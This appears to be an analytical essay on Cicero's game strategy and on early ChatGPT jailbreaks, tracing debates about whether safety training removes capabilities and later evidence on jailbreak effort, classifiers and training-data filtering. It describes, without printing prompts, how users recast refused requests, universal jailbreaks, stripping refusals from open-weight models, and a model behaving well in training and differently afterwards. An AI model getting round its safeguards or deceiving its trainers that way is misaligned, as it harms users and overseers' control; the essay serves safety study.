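Suppose, as an invented example, that a stab gains 2 centres and retaliation takes 5 from the attacker. If the chance of retaliation is p, the average gain is 2 − 5p centres, which is positive only if p is below 40%. If humans retaliate 60% of the time and bots never do, stabbing a known human loses 1 centre on average, and stabbing a known bot gains 2. If one of the six opponents is a bot and the attacker can't tell which, the chance of retaliation is five-sixths of 60%, or 50%, and the stab loses half a centre on average.

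| Unidentified bots among six opponents | Chance of retaliation | Average result of a stab (centres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | −1 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.5 |
| 2 | 40% | 0 |
| 3 | 30% | +0.5 |
| 6 | 0% | +2 |

A single hidden bot is safe because its opponents are afraid of the humans. With three bots, stabbing a random opponent is worthwhile, so the humans lose their protection too. This fits Mowshowitz's view that Cicero's success depended on bots being in the minority. With these numbers, a stab is worthwhile once the attacker is more than one-third sure that the target is a bot.

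Mowshowitz concluded that people's apparently irrational taste for revenge gives them an advantage once players know who they are dealing with. He noted that older computer opponents, such as those in *Civilization*, were programmed to retaliate in extreme ways, which solved the problem but could have significant drawbacks. He also worried about AI systems that would face similar situations in the real world, such as self-driving cars.

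### Brown's defence

Brown agreed that Cicero benefited from a reputation for tit-for-tat that it never had to earn. He thought this was reasonable in anonymous games with a large pool of players, where people should expect any opponent might retaliate.

The team also built this anonymity into the planner. When Cicero predicted what others would do, it treated them as unsure what kind of player it was. The planner represented the possible kinds with six values of λ, spread between 0.001 and 0.3 before some adjustments for the position. Each value is the gain in expected score that makes a better move about 2.7 times as likely relative to a worse one. A player with a λ of 0.3 would need a gain of 30 percentage points for that shift and would mostly play like a typical human, while a player with a λ of 0.001 would need only a tenth of a percentage point.

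Cicero chose its own moves with a λ of 0.003, near the calculating end of that range. Its planner modelled opponents as unaware of this, so Cicero could play a strong, obvious move without expecting them to prepare for it.

Brown said that if everyone knew which player was the bot, the team should change the planner so that opponents also knew its real λ. Cicero would then play a more mixed policy, varying its moves more at random, which would make it harder to predict and exploit.

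The random variation Brown described is a good answer to another of Mowshowitz's complaints, that Cicero made the natural move too often and assumed it could get away with it, but a weaker answer on revenge. It makes Cicero's move this turn harder to guess, but a player planning a stab also wants to know whether Cicero will retaliate over the next few game years. The change would not obviously lead Cicero to retaliate.

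Brown did not report any games with this version. The closest test is a later study by Wongkamjan and colleagues, in which people knew that a bot was present. They lied to Cicero more than to each other, and it still won most of the games. But the researchers measured lies, persuasion and broken commitments, not revenge, and players had to work out which opponents were bots. The study therefore does not show how Cicero would do against someone who could identify it from the first turn, asked for its plans every time and stabbed it whenever there was an opening.

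## What did the ChatGPT jailbreaks show about safety training?

Nearly all the evidence in Mowshowitz's post on ChatGPT comes from users who took requests that ChatGPT had refused, recast them as something else, and got answers. He concluded that if a system has a capability, someone will find a way to use it, that tuning the system's output does not remove the capability, and that the whole approach is therefore futile.

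The screenshots best support the claim about tuning. A model that refuses a request in one wording and answers it in another still has the ability to answer. Two days of examples can't establish the claim that someone will always find a way, which is a prediction about every future model. Whether the approach is futile depends on what it was for, as one LessWrong commenter pointed out by asking what exactly it was futile *to do*. Getting past a refusal also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Another reader wondered whether some of ChatGPT's instructions were real, since they looked like the work of someone who had only seen the task done in films.

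Mowshowitz wrote about "output tuning" and did not discuss RLHF, the training method behind ChatGPT's refusals. His argument applies to any training that changes a model's output without removing its knowledge. It applies less obviously to a separate filter, which ChatGPT also had at release. OpenAI expected the filter to miss some unsafe content and flag some harmless content. One user recalled that the site would colour a suspect question red and then answer it anyway.

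Mowshowitz also recorded that some attempts failed, and he saw signs that OpenAI was already adding safeguards. A commenter soon found that prompts copied word for word from the post no longer worked. A later reviewer on LessWrong concluded that the post had been useful at the time but had little lasting relevance. That is fair to the examples, which went out of date quickly, but the argument about capabilities lasted longer, and commenters on the post were already testing it.

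### Did the jailbreaks surprise OpenAI?

The post quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI. He thought OpenAI had probably believed it was trying hard to take precautions, but that nobody on its team was as creative at breaking things as the internet's users combined.

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped develop RLHF, replied that this showed a poor understanding of what was going on. The attacks were not hard to find, and OpenAI had warned of harmful answers when it released the model. Christiano read this warning as an admission that OpenAI had seen such failures, and thought any other reading made little sense.

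Yudkowsky's best evidence was that ChatGPT kept denying abilities it had. He suspected that the people who trained it believed those denials were mostly true. Christiano saw almost no chance of that, because nobody who knew how OpenAI had trained the model would expect the training to delete an ability. He thought ChatGPT had learned a style of denial from a few examples and then used it everywhere. In response to one prompt, it also denied about 80% of the time that it could generate random numbers, a denial OpenAI had no reason to teach it. Yudkowsky later accepted that OpenAI had probably not trained the replies in such detail.

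He also suggested how a company could settle this kind of argument in advance. Before a release, it could write down the best attacks it knew of and publish a hash of each description. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but anyone who later sees the text can check that it matches. Once users found the same attacks, the company could publish its descriptions and prove it had known about them. If users found something much worse, everyone would learn that too. OpenAI's warning was too general to prove this, since it would have been true whether users broke the model in a day or in a year.

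In an interview that The Post-Journal (2023) printed the following May, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the underlying technology had been around for months and that OpenAI knew the model's limitations well from customers who were already using it. This only partly supports Christiano. Murati was speaking with hindsight, in answer to a question about whether OpenAI had anticipated the response to ChatGPT. She added that the company had made changes on top of the base model, so its earlier customers had not tested quite the same thing.

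Christiano was very likely right that OpenAI knew jailbreaks were possible. Whether it expected so many, so quickly, remains unclear.

### What 324 testers missed

The next point of debate was whether a company could find these failures without releasing the model. One reader compared ChatGPT with a similar assistant that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had recently studied. Anthropic had paid 324 crowd workers to try to make its models misbehave, a practice called red-teaming. The reader had browsed the results and found even the most successful attacks on Anthropic's best RLHF model rather dull. Internet users had done far worse to ChatGPT within a day. Unless Anthropic was much better than OpenAI at RLHF, the crowd workers must have missed a lot.

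Anthropic's researchers reported that their own informal testing had found a successful class of attack that was absent from the crowd workers' data. The reader took this as a sign that internal testing is difficult. The reply was that it showed the opposite, because Anthropic had found the attack without a public release.

Both readings can be right. A small, skilled team can show that a model is breakable, since that takes only one example, but a large number of motivated strangers is much better placed to discover how bad the worst failure is. Another commenter said there were suddenly so many of these strangers because few people could have attacked earlier software, while most have a lifetime of practice at persuading others.

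### Were weak safeguards worth having?

Christiano agreed that OpenAI had no working strategy for preventing jailbreaks, but he still thought it was right to release ChatGPT with imperfect safeguards instead of none. The information was easy to find with a search engine, so the model added only a little convenience, and even less if the user had to work around the safeguards. He assumed OpenAI mainly wanted to avoid bad publicity and nudging ordinary users in bad directions. Safeguards that failed only under deliberate effort mostly achieved that. A visible failure would also give researchers inside and outside the company a clear problem to work on.

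This is a good answer to the charge of futility, at least for 2022. Safeguards that stop casual users have some value even if determined users can get around them. But the argument relies on the model providing little that a search engine couldn't. As models become able to do difficult technical work, bypassing equally weak safeguards becomes more dangerous.

Christiano saw some truth in the idea that public attacks are a useful source of learning, but suspected that OpenAI overstated it to justify releasing products sooner. The company did use what it learned. According to an account that Willison quoted in March 2023, OpenAI had one chatbot attack another and added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data, hoping it would learn to ignore them. Some LessWrong readers took the rapid improvement as evidence that OpenAI had planned all along to learn from public attacks. That evidence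 is weak, since a company caught by surprise would have done much the same.

### Patches over an intact capability

Yudkowsky offered a hypothesis about why the refusals failed. To predict much of the text on the internet, a neural network has to learn general abilities that many of its other functions may come to depend on. Later training discourages the network from using one of those abilities in certain situations. There are probably many simple adjustments that achieve this, and they are much easier to learn than removing the ability, so the network learns one of them and keeps the ability. A person who then tries unusual wordings is searching for one that the adjustment doesn't cover.

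Wei Dai, another LessWrong regular, found this plausible but asked why it worked so much better in people, who also don't forget a subject when they learn not to discuss it. One answer was that people are bad at keeping secrets, and rarely face thousands of strangers trying to extract one at the same time. Dai suggested that the amount of data might also matter, since models learn abilities from almost any text people have written but learn restraint from a much smaller set of labelled examples.

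Yudkowsky admitted that nobody could look inside a network well enough to check his hypothesis. The jailbreaks fit it, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that the training had not included enough varied examples. If that explanation is right, more training should eventually close most of the gaps, whereas under his hypothesis the ability stays intact underneath and each patch leaves other routes to it open.

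One commenter leaned towards the more hopeful view and forecast that jailbreaks would be easier to fix, at least for practical purposes, than made-up answers. The main difficulty with jailbreaks was generating strong enough attacks to train against. To stop a model from inventing facts, developers would have to reward it for having the right level of confidence, using human raters who make mistakes about the facts themselves. The same exchange included a guess that about 100 times as much human feedback would teach models of the time to express uncertainty properly. That is less than it sounds, because an earlier OpenAI project had used only about 20,000 comparisons between answers, while GPT-3 had trained on about 300 billion tokens of text.

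### Scott Alexander's objection

In December 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that the jailbreaks were worrying because OpenAI had put a remarkable amount of effort into stopping ChatGPT from saying offensive things. In his view, some of the world's leading researchers had used the best methods they had, and the chatbot still did things its makers had plainly tried to prevent.

He cited figures from Redwood Research, a safety organisation that had tried to train a story-writing model never to include violence. Redwood had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad outputs to halve the failure rate. Alexander guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again, but that the rate might never reach zero. If that pattern held, cutting failures to a thousandth of their original rate would take ten halvings, or about 60,000 examples. A large company could afford that, but a model with a hundred million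 users would still fail often.

He also thought RLHF could replace one fault in a model with another. Raters want answers that are helpful, true and inoffensive, and these aims sometimes conflict. Penalising unhelpful answers can encourage false ones, and penalising false ones can encourage offensive ones. He did not expect greater intelligence to solve the problem by itself, since ChatGPT could explain its rules eloquently and then break them.

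Alexander expected OpenAI to fix the immediate embarrassing problems and perhaps reach the usual standard of computer security, where an intelligence agency and a few obsessives can break in but everyone else uses the product as intended. He objected that this standard is not good enough once a single failure would be a disaster, and that it would also fail with a model clever enough to behave well during training and differently afterwards. The release-day jailbreaks have little bearing on the second objection, because the user was the one trying to get around the rules.

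### When a bypass exists but is expensive

Three years later, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried, including the leading models. For some models, however, the time they needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

The effort needed for a jailbreak also varied with the subject. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, so developers had evidently made some kinds of request harder than others. Saying only that a model "can be jailbroken" leaves out this difference.

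An invented example shows why a bypass almost always exists. Suppose each attempt has an independent probability *p* of getting past a safeguard. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1%, someone who tries ten times has about a 1% chance of success. A thousand attempts give a 63% chance, and ten thousand make success almost certain. The safeguard therefore stops nearly every casual user but fails against the internet as a whole. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures, so a determined expert will succeed more often than the formula predicts.

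This evidence supports Mowshowitz's prediction that someone will find a bypass, but not his conclusion that the approach is futile, unless the aim was to prevent every bypass. However, hours of expert work are a barrier only if each attacker has to repeat them. If the first person publishes a method that works for many requests, then until the developer responds, everyone else can copy it in minutes.

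Davies also found that a model's general ability poorly predicted how well it resisted attack. Differences in ability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). He attributed the progress to engineering work on safeguards. This supports Alexander's doubt that intelligence would solve the problem and counts against the idea that work on safeguards is wasted.

### Filters around the model

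Much of that engineering has gone into classifiers, separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. They can work even if the model has kept all its abilities and doesn't refuse reliably.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one such system. The researchers listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language, then had language models generate many artificial examples from the list. They trained one classifier on these examples to check the user's prompt and another to check the answer as the model produced it, so the system could stop an answer partway through.

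In a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Paid testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an earlier version, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would draw detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. But that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

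Anthropic then invited the public to attack the improved system. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels of the challenge within days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The result again fits the first of Mowshowitz's claims but not the last. The system could be broken, but it took a large group working for a prize, whereas people on Twitter had got past ChatGPT's refusals for fun.

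A classifier only helps while the developer controls the computer that runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers are public, can leave out the classifier and train away the refusals. Davies found such models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. We would expect such a gap if safety training is a patch over an ability that remains intact, as Yudkowsky described it, but the figure doesn't separate the effect of missing classifiers from that of weaker training.

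### Taking the knowledge out

In 2022, a reader of Alexander's essay suggested that developers could fix the problem more directly by leaving unwanted material out of the training data. The reader thought the obstacle was that developers needed a huge amount of text from the internet and didn't want to spend their time checking it.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, showed that software could do the checking. The researchers filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

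This suggests that developers can keep some capabilities out of a model if they start early enough. It doesn't contradict Mowshowitz, who said only that tuning *outputs* cannot remove a capability. The researchers found, however, that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. The models were also small, and a larger one might work out more of the missing material.

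Filtering suits knowledge that few legitimate users need, but it works badly when the same ability serves good and bad purposes. One commenter on the original post had noticed that ordinary refusals have this problem, since a chatbot that avoids every fact a criminal might want is also less useful to the police, chemistry students and crime novelists. Computer security is a harder case because finding a flaw to repair takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit, so removing the capability would also make a model worse at defensive work.

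### One model with two sets of safeguards

A developer can instead keep the capability and limit who can use it. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are built on the same model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

The arrangement is based on what Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky had argued about the first jailbreaks, that a model can refuse a request and still have the ability to carry it out. When Fable declines a request that Mythos would carry out, Anthropic is relying on safeguards to keep the user from reaching that ability. The company evidently thinks the safeguards are worth having, or it would gain little by offering two versions. But that is the seller's judgement, and the release does not measure how long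 a skilled attacker would need to get the restricted help out of Fable.

Mythos also depends on Anthropic choosing its customers well. An approved organisation, or anyone who gets hold of its account, has less need of a jailbreak.
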